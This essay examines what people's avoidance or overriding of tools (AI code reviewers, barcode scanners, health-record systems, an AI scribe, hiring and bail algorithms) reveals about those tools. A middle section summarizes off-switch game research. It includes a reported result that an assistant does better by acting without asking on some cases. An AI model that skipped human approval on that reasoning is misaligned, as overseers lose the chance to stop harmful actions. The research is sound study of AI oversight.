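Developers' silence is hard to interpret. In *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*, Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) studied 54,713 comments from three other agents. Developers marked 72.9% of Copilot's comments as resolved, 67.2% of Cursor's and 54.8% of Codex's. Of the 15,652 unresolved comments, only 1,056 had received a reply. Cynthia and colleagues read 470 of those discussions and found that in 114 the developer had accepted the advice without marking the comment as resolved, so almost a quarter of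 the apparent avoidance in this sample was actually use. In another 112 the developer had written the code that way on purpose, and in 67 the agent's suggestion was wrong. The paper takes its title from a developer's reply to Copilot, which clearly rejects the comment but doesn't explain what was wrong with it.

Refusals are more useful when people give reasons that someone can act on. In the survey reported in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 54% of developers said that AI reviews were incomplete at least half the time, and 39% complained of too many comments. Developers also traced wrong comments to missing knowledge, such as unwritten project conventions. In response, 46% gave the AI access to more code or documentation, and 25% added lessons from human reviewers to its instructions.

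Hospital staff also override many automatic checks in simpler software, including barcode scans of medicines. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* traced troublesome rule-based alerts to specific design faults. For example, an alert to verify a new patient's home medicines appeared if doctors opened the list before the pharmacist had finished with it. Training doctors to take that alert more seriously would not have helped.

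### When stopping a machine is evidence

AI safety researchers have worked out mathematically what someone can learn from a refusal. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyzes when a machine has reason to let a person switch it off. In the paper's model, a robot wants to do what is best for a person but is unsure what that is. It is considering an action worth U to the person, where U is negative if the action does harm. The robot can act at once, switch itself off (worth 0), or propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off.

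Suppose the drafting agent is about to send a report to a client. It estimates a 60% chance that sending the report is worth +10 to the consultant and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. Sending it at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. If the agent asks first, and the consultant knows whether the report is fit to send, the report goes out only if it is fit. Asking is then worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average, 4 more than sending at once.

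Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot never makes things worse by asking a perfectly rational person before it acts, and makes them strictly better whenever the action might turn out either good or bad. This is because the person's decision carries information about the action's value to them. A lightning strike could also stop the robot, but it would stop good and bad actions alike, so the robot would learn nothing from it.

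An employer who looks at override logs has the same problem as the robot, because both see that someone stopped an action and have to work out whether it was a bad one. How much they can learn depends on how often people stop the wrong things:

| Bad actions stopped | Good actions stopped | Likelihood ratio | Chance that a stopped action was bad | Average value of asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 9 | 86% | 5 |
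| 60% | 40% | 1.5 | 50% | 2 |
| 50% | 50% | 1 | 40% | 1 |

The likelihood ratio is the first column divided by the second, and the last two columns use the drafting agent's figures. When consultants stop 90% of bad reports and 10% of good ones, a stop is strong evidence that the report is bad. When they stop 60% of bad reports and 40% of good ones, a stopped report is as likely to be good as bad, and asking them is no better than sending every report immediately. If they stop reports at random, asking them is worse than not asking.

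Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also consider a person who makes more mistakes when less is at stake. In their formula, the chance that this person allows an action is 1 / (1 + e^(−U/β)), where a larger β means a more erratic person. If one action would help by an amount U and another would harm by the same amount, the likelihood ratio is e^(U/β). Doubling the stakes therefore squares the ratio, so 1.5 becomes 2.25 and 9 becomes 81. If people behave this way, a manager should give far more attention to consultants overriding an invoice total than to them changing a heading. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any pattern of human error, on the grounds that such formulas may be unrealistic.

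Some people should not have the switch at all. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The toddler can't judge whether something is wrong with the car's driving, so pressing the switch would give the car almost no information.

Adults may also lack information that the machine has. In an example from Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, an assistant has obtained some code to delete a person's files. The person knows which version of the operating system they have, and the assistant knows which version the code suits. Each of the four combinations is equally likely, and running the code has these values:

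| | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
|---|---|---|
| Person has the old version | +3 | −5 |
| Person has the new version | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person does best to refuse on the old version, where the average result is −1, and agree on the new one, where it is +2. The person then stops one of the two good combinations and one of the two bad ones. The refusals are rational, but because the likelihood ratio is 1, they give no evidence of whether the particular action was good or bad. Garber and colleagues show that the pair do better if the assistant runs code for the old version without asking and asks only about code for the new one, which raises the average value from 1 to 1.75.

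Similarly, a consultant who cannot see where the checking agent got its figures may sensibly reject a correct flag because flags of that kind are usually wrong.

### Ignoring good advice and following bad advice

Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, found its clinicians ignoring a tool that could have helped them. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) describes a trial of the tool, which OpenAI funded and helped to analyse. The tool, AI Consult, was simpler than an agent. It read clinicians' notes as they wrote them and showed a red pop-up when it detected a serious problem. Penda randomly gave it to half the clinicians in each clinic. The software ran silently for the others, so Penda could count the red alerts they would have seen.

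At first, clinicians who saw the pop-ups finished 35–40% of visits with a red alert still outstanding, about the same as clinicians who didn't see them. Penda reviewed the red alerts and found them generally sound, so an employer who judged the advice by whether clinicians acted on it would have wrongly scrapped the tool.

Penda's staff then watched clinicians at work and found that the software had become so slow that its advice often came too late. Some clinicians also wrote their notes after the patient had gone to collect medicine. Penda made the tool faster, adjusted what triggered an alert, coached clinicians to write notes during the visit, and showed them how they ranked against colleagues. The share of visits that ended with a red alert fell to 20%, but stayed at 40% in the other group.

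During the main study period, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it, as judged by independent doctors who read the notes. In the first month, the reductions had been about 6% and 4%, neither statistically distinguishable from zero. So avoidance had been a warning partly about the tool, which was at fault in its speed and timing, and partly about the clinicians' habits. Because Penda changed the software and coached the staff over the same few months, the trial cannot show how much each contributed. It also does not rule out algorithm aversion, a reluctance to trust an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake.

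People can also be bad at telling which advice to ignore. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, participants received advice from a decision aid called Caskade, which was sound on eight trials and wrong on four. They refused 32% of the wrong advice and 25.4% of the sound advice, so they were only about 1.3 times as likely to refuse advice when it was wrong. Among participants who sometimes followed the sound advice and sometimes refused it, refusing roughly doubled the average error, from 32.9 to 68.9. Participants who reported more trust in the aid followed it more often, but trust accounted for only about a fifth of the variation.

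People can follow wrong advice from a tool, which Parasuraman and Riley call misuse, so the absence of avoidance is weak evidence that nothing is wrong. They describe people who let an automatic cue replace their own watchfulness. Such people, experts as well as beginners, miss problems that the machine did not flag and carry out instructions they should have questioned.

In flight-simulator experiments that Parasuraman and Riley describe, participants detected more than 70% of engine malfunctions when they monitored the engines themselves. They detected far fewer when automation did the monitoring and they had other tasks. When watching the automation was their only task, they caught nearly everything, so the failures were noticeable to someone with time to look. Participants were also less watchful when the automation's reliability stayed constant than when it varied. If office workers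 behave the same way, they may override a drafting agent less often per mistake when its error rate is low and steady than when its quality varies.

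## What workarounds in hospital record systems revealed

A nurse giving out medicines on a ward has to get five things right: the patient, the drug, the dose, the time and the route, such as by mouth or into a vein. Many hospitals use barcodes to check these. The nurse scans the medicine and the patient's wristband, and the software compares them with the doctor's order and raises an alert if something doesn't match. This system is much simpler than an AI agent and its purpose is hard to object to, but nurses often bypass it. Researchers have studied why for about two decades, often by watching nurses on the wards.

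### Fifteen ways round a barcode scanner

Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues (2008), in *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems*, studied five American hospitals between 2003 and 2006. They expected any single method to miss something, so they watched nurses give medicines, interviewed nurses, pharmacists and managers, sat in on staff meetings, and analysed a month of override records from four of the hospitals. At the fifth hospital, a team of clinicians, managers and engineers examined how each step of the process could fail. They listed 202 possible failures, 92 of which involved the barcode system.

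The researchers found 15 types of workaround. In seven, staff skipped a step, such as scanning the wristband. In one, they did the steps out of order, recording a dose as given before the patient had swallowed it. In the other seven, staff changed or added a step. For example, some nurses muted the alarm so that it wouldn't disturb patients, and some scanned one packet twice instead of scanning two.

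These workarounds had 31 probable causes. Eleven concerned the technology, such as flat batteries and screens that were hard to navigate. Twelve concerned the organisation, such as a pharmacy that sent out medicines without readable barcodes. Some labels were unreadable because someone had covered them with another label reminding nurses to scan. Three causes concerned the tasks, two the patients and three the surroundings. For example, a patient might be too agitated to scan, or noise on the ward might drown out the alarm.

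One technological cause was too much confidence in the scanner. Some nurses stopped checking the drug's name and dose by eye because they relied on the scanner to catch any mistake. A workaround can therefore come from trusting a tool as well as from disliking it.

Most causes could lead to several workarounds, and most workarounds had several possible causes. Koppel and colleagues linked 19 of the 31 causes to one workaround, giving a medicine without scanning it. A manager who knows only that a nurse didn't scan the medicine therefore has 19 possible explanations, most of which don't involve a defect in the scanner or its software.

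The override records often left the cause unclear, even though the software asked nurses for a reason each time they recorded a dose without a matching scan. The records covered 307,698 doses, and nurses overrode the check for 10.3% of them. For 24,620 of the 31,772 overrides, they reported a scanning failure without specifying whether the barcode, the scanner or something else was at fault. The reasons for overriding the patient check were clearer. In 3,631 of 6,035 cases, the patient had no readable wristband. Nurses reported seeing no need to scan for only three medicine overrides and one patient override, but they may not have wanted to tell their employer that.

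### How a patient's barcode ends up on a cart

Nurses at these hospitals sometimes made copies of a patient's barcode and scanned those instead of the wristband. One reason was that the computer that worked with the scanner sat on a cart, which might be too big for the patient's room or have to stay in the corridor, plugged in. Another was that the wristband might be wet, torn or chewed, or under the blankets of someone who had just fallen asleep. Nurses stuck the copies to carts, doorjambs, clipboards and even the scanner. Some wore several patients' barcodes on a belt ring or on their sleeves.

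When a nurse scans the copy, the software confirms that the medicine matches the patient whose barcode is on the cart. But it can't check whether that patient is the one in the bed. If the nurse walks into the wrong room or picks the wrong barcode from the ring, a patient may get someone else's medicine without any alert.

When a nurse scans a copy of a patient's barcode, the log contains what looks like a correct scan. Koppel and colleagues learned about this practice from observation, interviews, meetings and the failure analysis, but do not list the logs among their sources for it. If nurses who used to override the patient check began to scan copies instead, the hospital's override rate would fall, and a manager could easily mistake this for better compliance.

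Patient Safety Solutions' *More on Workarounds* (2020) describes a nurse who could not scan a crinkled barcode or read the tiny number printed beneath it. She was about to copy the medicine's number from the computer screen and paste it into the box for typing in the barcode. The software would then have compared the order with itself and found a match, even if the packet held the wrong medicine.

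An AI agent that needs a person's approval before it acts can have the same problem. If the consultancy's drafting agent can't send a report until a consultant confirms having read it, busy consultants may confirm without opening the report. The log would still show that a person had approved every report.

The barcode system was still useful. In one year at the four East Coast hospitals, 23,828 alerts apparently led staff to change what they were about to do, such as giving a drug to the wrong patient. That was nearly four alerts for every 1,000 times staff gave a medicine or identified a patient. The hospitals also reduced several workarounds by changing equipment and policies. In one hospital system, staff who had seen batteries fail began charging them constantly, which wore them out faster, and the hospitals eventually replaced every battery.

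### Where the reasons lie

Koppel's team studied a tool with one narrow job. Blijleven, Koelemeijer and colleagues (2017), in *Workarounds Emerging From Electronic Health Record System Usage*, looked at the software in which a large Dutch university hospital keeps its notes and orders its drugs and tests. They observed 31 doctors, 13 nurses and 3 clerks, recorded about 200 hours of video of the screens, and interviewed the staff afterwards about what they had done. They identified 15 reasons for workarounds and sorted them by where they lay:

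| Where the reason lay | Reasons |
|---|---|
| Persons (5) | Not knowing how to do something; not being skilled enough to do it; making reminders; getting colleagues to notice something; copying or obeying colleagues |
| Technology (4) | Awkward design; crashes and faults; unhelpful display of data; fields that demanded too much or too little detail |
| Organisation (4) | Saving time; old records that the hospital had not transferred; compulsory questions nobody could answer; missing options |
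| Tasks (2) | Having to do two things at once; wanting to attend to the patient instead of the screen |

Only four of the reasons are problems with the technology. A hospital that treated every workaround as a software fault would often ask the vendor for a redesign when it needed to train staff or change a policy instead.

People using software can't always tell whether a limit comes from the software or from their hospital's policy. One doctor wanted to prescribe 3.75 mg of prednisone a day, or one and a half 2.5 mg tablets. The software offered only 2.5 mg or 5 mg, so he ordered 2.5 mg and wrote the right dose in several text fields. He thought the software couldn't account for patients breaking a tablet in half. It could have handled the order, but the hospital had chosen to limit the list to what its pharmacy stocked. The researchers would have blamed the software if they hadn't looked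 beyond the interview and discovered the policy.

However, Blijleven and colleagues counted types of reason, not workarounds. A single type, such as awkward design, could account for more workarounds than several others combined, so technology may have caused more than 4 in 15 workarounds.

Some of their classifications are also debatable. Staff who couldn't find an efficient way back to the main screen sometimes restarted the whole program. The researchers attribute this to the users' lack of skill, but a designer might blame the navigation. Staff also put important information in a field meant for discharge criteria because it appeared as soon as a colleague opened the patient's record, although the next person to enter real discharge criteria would erase the information. The researchers place this habit under "persons" too, but it suggests that the software lacked a prominent place for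 urgent notes.

The same behaviour can have different causes in different places. Earlier researchers had classed copying text from old notes into new ones as a way to save time. Doctors at the Dutch hospital also copied old notes, but they said they did so because the official template made them scroll up and down, placed its buttons inconsistently and contained too much irrelevant material. Counting copied notes at both hospitals would not have revealed this difference.

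The hospital had used its new system for about half a year when the observations began. At first, workarounds caused by not knowing how to use the software were far more common than any others. As staff gained experience, these became rarer, and those with other causes, such as how the software displayed data, became more prominent. If an employer counts workarounds soon after introducing an agent, the count may therefore reflect the training more than the agent itself.

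A later review of 62 studies, *Workarounds in Electronic Health Record Systems* (Blijleven, Hoxha and Jaspers, 2022), extended the list from 15 reasons to 22. Eight relate to the technology, six to people, four to the organisation, three to tasks and one to the surroundings. The technology's share rose from 27% to 36% only because the researchers had read about more hospitals, which is another reason not to treat such shares as a measure of blame.

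One of the new reasons was lack of trust in the software. The 2017 study had found no cases of people turning to paper because they trusted it more, which it attributed to the hospital no longer accepting paper orders. Staff may still have distrusted the system, but they had no other way to place an order. If an employer removes every alternative to an AI agent, distrust will be just as hard to see in workers' behaviour.

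Given these findings, a workaround is fairly good evidence that the tool, rules and work don't fit together in some way, but much weaker evidence of why. This distinction may matter less at first to an employer than to a developer. If the consultancy connects a drafting agent to an out-of-date client list, staff who keep their own list are responding to a real problem, and the agent as they experience it serves them badly. But switching to another vendor's agent connected to the same list would not help.

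### Workarounds and medication errors

Koppel's team described the errors that workarounds could cause but did not count actual errors. For *Association between workarounds and medication administration errors in bar-code-assisted medication administration* (2018), van der Veen, van den Bemt and colleagues counted the medication errors nurses made. Three trained pharmacy students accompanied 272 nurses on medicine rounds in four Dutch hospitals and recorded how the nurses gave 5,793 doses to 1,230 patients. The nurses knew they were being observed but not exactly what the students were recording. After each round, the students compared their notes with the hospital's rules to identify workarounds.

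After adjustment for other factors, the odds of an error were 3.06 times as high when the nurse had used a workaround (95% confidence interval 2.49 to 3.78). If one in ten doses given without a workaround had an error, about one in four doses given with a workaround would have one.

This is the best evidence here that workarounds endanger patients, but it doesn't prove that they cause the errors. Missed doses made up 78% of the errors, while drugs that nobody had ordered made up 8% and wrong doses 6%. A scan checks a medicine that a nurse is about to give, so skipping it could lead to a wrong drug, but it's harder to see how that would make a nurse forget a dose. A rushed shift could easily cause both the skipped scan and the forgotten dose.

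A second analysis of the same observations makes that explanation more plausible. Van der Veen, Taxis and colleagues (2020), in *Factors associated with workarounds in barcode‐assisted medication administration in hospitals*, found workarounds in 62.7% of doses (the earlier paper gives 66%). Staffing was the strongest predictor, with the odds of a workaround 5.61 times as high when each nurse had six or more patients as when each had five or fewer. The odds were 3.60 times as high in the evening as in the early morning, and 2.59 times as high on Mondays as on Sundays.

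The scanners were presumably the same on Mondays as on Sundays, so the difference must come from the work. But a nurse with four patients can put up with a slow check that a nurse with seven cannot, so nurses might have kept using a faster scanner even on busy shifts. Each hospital also used different software, and the average nurse had six or seven patients in two of the hospitals and four or five in the other two, so part of the apparent effect of staffing could come from the software.

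Nurses with more than two years' experience were not significantly less likely to use workarounds. This is consistent with what happened at the Dutch university hospital, because these four hospitals had used barcodes for at least two years and most of the nurses were past the learning stage. The share of medicines with a barcode made no significant difference either, but the researchers could only compare hospitals above 99% with those below it, so the result is weak evidence about hospitals where barcodes are often missing.

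The observers in the Netherlands found workarounds in nearly two-thirds of doses, while nurses in the American logs overrode the check for about a tenth. The figures are not directly comparable, because they come from different countries and decades and an override is only one way to bypass the system. Still, an employer who saw only the override log would probably have greatly underestimated how often nurses departed from the rules.

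### Whom a workaround serves

A workaround can do what the worker wants and still be bad for the employer or for the person the work is supposed to help. At the Dutch university hospital, doctors had to re-enter a do-not-resuscitate order each time a patient returned, although the order was valid for up to a year. Some patients came back every week, so doctors entered the order once and left it. This saved them time, but the rule was meant to catch patients who had changed their minds. Without that check, staff might withhold resuscitation from someone who now wanted it.

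Other workarounds take extra time for the worker but benefit the patient. Some doctors made notes on paper during consultations and typed them up afterwards so that they could look at the patient instead of the screen. Blijleven and colleagues judge that this made care better but less efficient. A manager trying to reduce the time doctors spent on records might have wanted to stop it.

Workarounds can also harm colleagues. Doctors in other departments found they could add comments to their patient lists by using a field the vendor had created for the newborn intensive care unit. The practice spread quickly because it solved a real problem, but it annoyed the unit's staff, who thought it abused their field and polluted their records.

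Boonstra, Jonker and colleagues (2021), in *Persisting workarounds in Electronic Health Record System use*, asked staff at another Dutch hospital who gained and who lost from workarounds. The hospital had introduced its record system more than two years earlier, so these were not early problems with a new system. The researchers interviewed 17 people, observed six, and found 11 workarounds still in use. According to the staff, ten of the 11 benefited the person using them, mostly by saving time or making the work flow better, while seven carried a risk for patients. Some helped a patient and also put that patient at risk. For example, a nurse who left the noisy computer cart outside at night let patients sleep, but could not see an error message on its screen.

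One doctor said that entering a new patient's history properly had taken two hours, whereas writing it down took ten minutes. Another said that when colleagues order antibiotics without filling in an end date, the system continues to list the drug after the patient has stopped taking it, which affects what the next doctor prescribes. The person who saves time by leaving a field empty is often not the one who has to deal with the missing information.

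These are users' opinions, and the study did not measure the benefits or risks themselves. People may also keep quiet about practices that could get them into trouble. Most of those interviewed denied sharing their login details, but five members of the support team said it happened. Interviews, like logs, can therefore miss workarounds.

Boonstra and colleagues think workarounds persisted because doctors had the professional authority to depart from the system, the system obstructed established ways of working, and the supplier didn't support the changes needed. Other evidence suggests such problems are widespread. Patient Safety Solutions cites a 2020 review of 33 studies of nurses' workarounds, which concluded that poor usability was still a key concern after decades of development. *Facilitators and Barriers Associated With the Use of Barcode Technologies*, a more recent review, still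 lists missing or unusable barcodes, inflexible systems and poor maintenance among the obstacles to scanning.

Some workarounds preserve the protection that the rule was meant to provide. Lichtner and Dowding, in *Mindful Workarounds in Bar Code Medication Administration*, suggest judging a workaround by whether the nurse still does every check that prevents errors: confirming that the barcode belongs to the patient, using it to open the right record, matching the medicine to the order before giving it, and dealing with one patient at a time. If a wristband isn't on the patient's wrist, a nurse can ask for the patient's name and date of birth, compare them with the wristband and then scan it. This breaks the rule but still confirms that the barcode belongs to the patient, whereas a nurse who scans a barcode on a doorjamb without asking the patient anything skips that check.

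Following the rules can also let an error through. If a doctor enters an order in the wrong patient's record, every scan will match and the software will approve the drug. Lichtner and Dowding cite a nurse who noticed such orders because she knew her patients well enough to tell that the drug was not for them. Their argument is conceptual and does not measure how often this happens. But it implies that an employer learns more by asking whether the work still got the protection the procedure was meant to provide than by asking whether staff followed the procedure.

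Even a worker's own wishes can conflict. The doctor who prescribed the wrong dose of prednisone and corrected it in the notes said he was "one hundred percent sure" that this would eventually cause an error for one of his patients. The workaround got the prescription done that day, as he wanted, but on reflection he thought it dangerous, so his behaviour was a poor guide to his considered interest.

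### An AI scribe at Vanderbilt

Asking people for their reasons and tracing each one to its source also works for AI tools. *Enterprise-wide simultaneous deployment of ambient scribe technology* (Wright, Nall and colleagues, 2025) describes a rollout at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee, which gave more than 2,400 clinicians access to an ambient scribe on 15 January 2025. The scribe records a consultation, with the patient's consent, and drafts the clinician's notes. It is simpler than an agent because it leaves everything after the draft to the clinician. Clinicians didn't have to use the scribe, pay for it or see more patients in return.

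By the end of March, 1,223 clinicians had tried the scribe, and 1,032 had used it in the previous 30 days. In the last week of March, it contributed to 20.1% of notes from outpatient and emergency visits. A sceptical manager might conclude that clinicians had rejected it for the other four notes out of five.

However, that figure includes the notes of people who never tried the scribe. If the active users each wrote as many notes as their colleagues, they used the scribe for a little under half of their visits. The share of clinicians who adopted it also depends on who had access. If Vanderbilt had given licences only to the 1,223 people who went on to try the scribe, adoption would have been 100% with the same tool and the same users. Wright and colleagues make a similar point and say they wanted to offer the scribe to as many people as possible, not to get everyone to use it.

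Vanderbilt would have learned little about the reasons for low use by waiting for complaints. The help desk received only 34 requests about the scribe in the whole period, and few clinicians visited the support booths. Support staff therefore went round the clinics to find out what was stopping people. From these visits, direct feedback and a survey, Wright and colleagues compiled separate lists of reasons for clinicians who had never tried the scribe and for those who had stopped or used it only sometimes. The reasons can also be sorted by where they lie:

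| Where the reason lies | Never tried the scribe | Stopped or used it only sometimes |
|---|---|---|
| The tool | Did not work on Android phones | Errors; wordy drafts; too little control over style; editing took longer than the usual method; missed nuances of consent discussions; no support for copying earlier notes forward; unsuited to patients with many complex problems |
| Circumstances | Did not know about it; had no time to set it up; had no suitable Apple device | Patients worried about the recording |
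| The clinician's own view | Already happy with the existing method; reluctant to use AI for notes | Worried about the recording |

Clinicians who had tried the scribe mostly gave reasons that concerned the tool, while those who hadn't mostly gave other reasons. This is partly because people can't complain about the wording of drafts they have never seen. People who stop using a tool, or use it for only part of their work, therefore usually provide better evidence about its quality than people who never start. Wright and colleagues don't report how many clinicians gave each reason, so we can't tell whether wordy drafts or Android phones reduced use more.

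Partial use can also show good judgement. Some clinicians decided that the scribe was better suited to visits about a single problem. A clinician who uses it for a sore throat but writes notes by hand for a patient with five chronic illnesses has found a limit of the tool, and may be getting all the benefit it can offer. An employer who pushed that clinician to use it for every visit could make the notes worse.

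Of those who responded to the survey, 79.0% said the scribe had improved their documentation, and on average they thought it saved them six minutes per visit. Vanderbilt did not measure either effect, and it takes a trial to establish whether scribes save that much time. Most respondents (90.9%) said they would be disappointed to lose the scribe, including 67.0% who would be very disappointed.

But Vanderbilt sent the survey only to people who had used the scribe, so it can't show what clinicians who never tried it thought. Only 209 of the 947 recipients (22.1%) replied, and about 190 of them said they would miss the scribe. The true figure among all 947 would be 20% if none of the users who didn't reply would miss it, and 98% if all of them would. It is probably well between the two, but as Wright and colleagues acknowledge, enthusiasts may have been more likely to answer.

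## The case that avoidance says more about workers than about the tool

Some clinicians at Vanderbilt never opened the scribe because they were happy with how they already wrote notes. Some decision-making researchers think such avoidance is common, and that people who try a tool often reject it for bad reasons too. Workers may stick to a habit, overrate their own judgement, fear for their jobs, or prefer a way of working that suits them better than it suits their employer. If good tools regularly lose users for these reasons, low use is weak evidence that a tool is bad.

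Experts and laypeople have often preferred a person's forecast to a formula's, even though formulas tend to be more accurate. In 1954 Paul Meehl reviewed 20 studies that compared people's predictions with those of statistical formulas, on subjects such as academic results and parole violations, and found that the formulas did better. A later analysis of 136 studies of health and behaviour found that formulas had an average advantage of 10%. These formulas were far simpler than an AI agent, but anyone who judged them by their popularity would have rejected the better forecaster. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) cite both reviews in *Algorithm Aversion*, which investigates why people prefer human forecasts.

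### Losing faith in a better forecaster

Dietvorst and colleagues ran five experiments in which people predicted real outcomes and then bet money on either a person's forecasts or a statistical model's. In three of them, participants played admissions officers and predicted how well business students had done from application data such as test scores and work experience. In the other two, they ranked US states by the number of airline passengers leaving them. The samples ranged from 206 to 1,036 people. The model was always more accurate. Human forecasts had 15–29% more error than the model's for the students and 90–97% more for the states.

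In four of the experiments, the researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups before the bet. One group saw the model's forecasts alongside the true results, one saw a person's forecasts (usually their own), one saw both, and one saw neither. In all four experiments, people who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to bet on it than people who had not. Across the whole project, 83% of the participants who saw both had watched the model beat the person, and they were still among the least likely to choose it. When the researchers counted only those who had seen the model win, the effect remained statistically significant in three of the four experiments. In the first experiment, betting on the model would have earned participants an average bonus of $1.78, compared with $1.38 for betting on themselves.

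Watching the model make mistakes lowered people's confidence in it in every comparison, whereas watching a person make larger mistakes lowered confidence in the person in only one of four. Part of the loss of confidence in the model was reasonable, because participants in the largest experiment who had no experience of the model expected it to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right, and it ranked only six. But these participants also expected to get 17 right themselves and would have managed about two, so experience should have lowered their confidence in themselves as well.

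Some participants in that experiment didn't bet on the model even though they thought it was more likely than they were to be exactly right. Among all who thought this, 63% bet on the model if they hadn't seen it perform, and 55% did if they had. The eight-point gap is modest, but a belief that they were more accurate than the model can't explain it.

If workers treat agents in the same way, abandonment becomes much harder to interpret. Suppose consultants make a serious error in 7% of the reports they write by hand, while a good agent makes a serious error in 5% of its reports and a bad agent in 10%. If every consultant gave up an agent at its first serious error, 64% would have given up the good agent after 20 reports and 88% would have given up the bad one. Abandonment would be only 1.4 times as likely with a bad agent as with a good one, so it would raise the probability that an agent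 is bad from 50% to 58%. Real workers are presumably more forgiving, and the more they tolerate occasional errors, the more an employer can learn when they do give up an agent.

The experiments differ from office work in ways that could matter. Participants made one choice for all the forecasts that counted, whereas a consultant can use an agent for some reports and not others, and can change their mind later. Many participants also kept choosing the model after seeing it err, and others rejected it without having seen it at all, so avoidance must have other causes that the experiments did not uncover.

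### When people prefer the algorithm

Other experiments have found people more willing to take advice from an algorithm than from a person. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, asked people to make an estimate, showed them some advice and let them revise. The measure was "weight on advice", the share of the distance to the advice that someone moved:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

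In one experiment, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph and then read that the answer might be 163 pounds. Some were told that the figure came from an algorithm, others that it was the average guess of earlier participants. Both descriptions were true, because the algorithm averaged those guesses. People who were told it came from an algorithm typically moved 45% of the way from their first guess to the advice, and the others moved 30%.

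The same thing happened when people predicted the chart positions of songs (37% against 21%) and how attractive one stranger would find another (38% against 26%). Logg and colleagues then asked 119 researchers to predict the results of the attraction experiment, and on average the researchers expected people to give more weight to the human advice.

These results conflict with Dietvorst's less than they seem to. Logg's participants had not seen the algorithm make a mistake, and in Dietvorst's experiments too, people who had seen no forecasts chose the model more often than the person. Logg's participants were also comparing an algorithm with strangers. The preference for algorithms weakened when the alternative was the participant's own judgement. Similarly, Dietvorst's participants were more willing to bet on the model against someone else than against themselves. In Logg's research, people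 who made forecasts for a living also gave algorithmic advice less weight than laypeople did, which made their forecasts less accurate.

Consultants deciding whether to use a drafting agent are mostly in the position where aversion was strongest, because they are skilled, would otherwise do the work themselves, and see the agent's mistakes. Clients who have never watched it draft anything might trust it too much. An agent might therefore gain users quickly on reputation and lose some of them when they first see it make mistakes, even if it performed equally well throughout.

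Some of this resistance may be to losing control. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey ran three further experiments, with money at stake, in which people chose between their own forecasts and an algorithm's. People were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. The adjustments made many of the forecasts worse, though an adjusted forecast can still be better than one that ignores the algorithm.

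If the consultancy let people only accept or reject a draft, some would reject good drafts that they would happily have used after changing a paragraph. If the firm then allowed edits, both edits and real use could rise. The edits would be poor evidence of faults in the drafts, because some people would make them mainly to feel that the report was theirs.

### Managers who overruled a hiring test

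Laboratory experiments can show that people reject good advice, but not how often they do so in real jobs, where workers know things an experimenter does not. Economists have tried to find out by looking at what happened after workers overrode the advice they were given.

Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that hired for low-skilled service work, similar to data entry or call-centre jobs. The firms introduced an online test that rated each applicant green, yellow or red. They encouraged managers to consider the ratings but let them hire whomever they liked. The data from the testing period cover about 400,000 applicants, 91,000 hires and 445 managers.

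The main measure of a good hire was how long the person stayed. This mattered because half of the workers who left did so within 99 days, after the firm had paid for several weeks of training. The firms introduced the test at different sites at different times, so sites that had it could be compared with sites that did not yet have it. People hired with the test stayed just over 25% longer, so the test provided useful information.

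Hoffman and colleagues counted an exception each time a manager hired an applicant over a better-rated one, then divided the total by the largest number possible. If a manager with two jobs to fill has three green and two yellow applicants and hires one of each, the yellow hire passes over two greens, which makes two exceptions. Hiring both yellows would have made six, so the exception rate is 33%. The average exception rate was 22%.

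Managers who overruled the hiring test more often made hires who left sooner. Those whose exception rate was one standard deviation higher made hires who stayed 6–7% less time, even compared with colleagues at the same site. Sites with more exceptions also gained less from the introduction of the test. If managers had overruled the test only when they knew something useful, such as how an applicant performed at interview, they should have made better hires than managers who always followed it.

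This could be misleading if some managers had weak green applicants and rightly preferred the yellow ones. Hoffman and colleagues therefore looked at applicants whom a manager first passed over and then hired in a later month. Green applicants passed over for a red one stayed about 14% longer than the red one, and yellow applicants passed over for a red one stayed about 12% longer. Green applicants passed over for a yellow one stayed 4% longer, though that estimate is too imprecise to rule out no difference.

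The records also didn't show who was offered a job, so a manager whose offers were turned down by every green applicant would seem to have ignored the test. However, the result held in groups with at least as many green applicants as jobs, where it is less likely that all of them declined. Output per hour, which was recorded for about a quarter of hires, gave no sign that managers were accepting less loyal workers because they were faster.

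The managers may have been mistaken, but they may also have had different goals from the firm's. Hoffman and colleagues mention research on elite professional firms in which shared leisure interests strongly influenced who got hired. A manager who overrules the test to hire someone who shares a hobby gains a companion at work, while the firm bears most of the cost when that person leaves. In that case, the avoidance is better evidence of what the manager wants than of how well the test works.

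### Judges who overruled a bail algorithm

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) covers 37,855 bail cases handled by 62 judges in an American city between October 2016 and March 2020. The law told the judges to release most defendants before trial while keeping down the number who failed to appear or were arrested again. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk and recommended release or detention. Judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of those to detain, or 18% overall.

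Counting how many released defendants got into trouble would not be a fair test, because a strict judge who releases only the safest people will have a low count without being skilled at prediction. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 80% of defendants, they asked what would have happened if the court had instead released the 80% with the lowest risk scores:

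effect of overrides = judge's misconduct rate − algorithm's misconduct rate at the same release rate

A positive result means the judge's disagreements with the algorithm made decisions worse. A judge who was stricter than the algorithm but ranked people's risk in the same order would score zero.

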